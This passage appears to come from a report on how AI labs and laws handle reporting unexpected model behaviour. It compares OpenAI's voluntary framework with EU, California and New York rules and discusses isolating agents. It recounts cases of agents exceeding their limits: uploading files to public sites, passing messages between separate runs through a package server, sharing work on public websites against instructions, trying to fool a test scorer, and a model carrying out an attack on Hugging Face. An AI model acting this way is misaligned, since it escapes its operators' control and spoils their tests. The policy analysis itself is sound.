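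| Models uploaded files to public sites, in one case to have something to cite | The model and the public internet |
| Agents used the package server to exchange requests and answers | Separate training runs |
| Agents told to use only local files shared a workbook through public sites | Agents working together, and anyone who found the files |

A search for unknown paths would have missed the first two cases, because OpenAI already knew the path. A model writes such summaries to continue a long task, but OpenAI didn't know that the model was also using them to change its own later behaviour.

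Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. This would be much faster than for the leaked-key case, which OpenAI discovered on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published 114 days later.

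OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Delay matters most to outsiders in these cases. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold a case, as Forlini notes. OpenAI itself warns against using the published cases to estimate how common such behaviour is, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

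### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have each set legal duties, but New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The following table compares these rules with the voluntary ones.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What calls for a report | Time allowed | Does it cover internal tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
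| EU code of practice | In use; OpenAI has signed it | Security breaches and serious harm | Depends on the harm | Unclear for models that are never released |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Yes, but few would qualify |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Yes, but few would qualify |
| US agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses | No fixed period | Yes |
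| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Cases OpenAI decides to publish | 6 or 12 business days, or none | Yes |

The EU code supports the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The attack on Hugging Face could plausibly count as a security breach. But the experimental model that carried out most of it was never meant for release, and it is uncertain how far duties designed for models on the market apply to such a model. The Next Web points out that the wiki case doesn't fit clearly into either of the code's categories.

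New York's law applies to powerful models that companies develop or operate in the state as well as those they release, so it can cover an internal test. The injury requirement is harder to meet. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the July attack, so an identical attack in 2027 would probably not require a report under either definition.

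California's SB 53 has a similar injury condition, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply to agents that tried to fool its scorer. The company would be the first to judge whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk.

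Reporting deadlines also do little to reveal connections that nobody has discovered. New York's 72-hour period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, so such a deadline would not have sped up the disclosure. In the Medicare case, the deadline would have expired by 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. But that breach caused no known injury, and a report under the law would have gone to New York State, whose public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so the victim might not have learned of it.

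Two other provisions may be more useful for finding hidden connections. Large developers will have to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which could draw attention to a weakness before anyone is hurt. The public will also be able to report suspected incidents to the state, according to Infobae. If an affected company and an AI developer both reported to the same office, staff there could match their evidence. The penalties are a weaker incentive, since a first violation costs at most $1 million, as much as OpenAI was spending every two days to review its agents' records.

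The American agencies' definitions fit the 2026 cases better. They cover near-misses as well as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's limits, in development, testing or use, even if no outsider is affected. But they exclude actions caused by prompt injection, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out, so they don't cover an agent that obeys instructions in a supplier's small print. Many of the connections that outsiders exploit are therefore left to ordinary rules on cybersecurity incidents.

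### The price of separation

OpenAI's package server was itself a safety measure, because it let thousands of runs get software without contacting public sites directly. It also made their work more reliable. Without it, each run would have needed its own way to get software. A fixed set of packages is safer, but somebody has to keep it up to date, and an agent that needs a missing package can't finish its task.

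OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. Blocking connections without changing the tasks may therefore give agents more reason to look for a way around the block. The operator also needs to withdraw tasks that have become impossible, or reward agents for reporting that they can't do them.

OpenAI also holds that communication between agents is not in itself a problem, since agents can finish a large job faster by dividing it. In one of its six disclosed cases, unauthorised messages had an apparently good effect. An agent read that others had found the same task impossible, called this "significant evidence", and concluded that its own answer was probably incomplete. That may be better than inventing an answer, but it still spoils a test of what one agent can do alone.

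The workbook case suggests how to keep most of the benefit of connecting agents. Those agents were supposed to work together but couldn't open one another's local files, so they used public websites. A shared folder that their operator recorded and watched would have met the same need. Agents on separate tasks, as in July's tests, had no such need, and there was little to lose by keeping them apart.

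The wholesaler's invoice runs don't need to read one another's drafts, so each can have a private folder, but they all need the same exchange rates. The accounts department can publish a currency table that every run can read but none can change. An agent that finds a mistake can send a correction to the manager, who checks it before the other runs use it. Corrections will take longer to reach the other runs, perhaps a morning instead of a minute.
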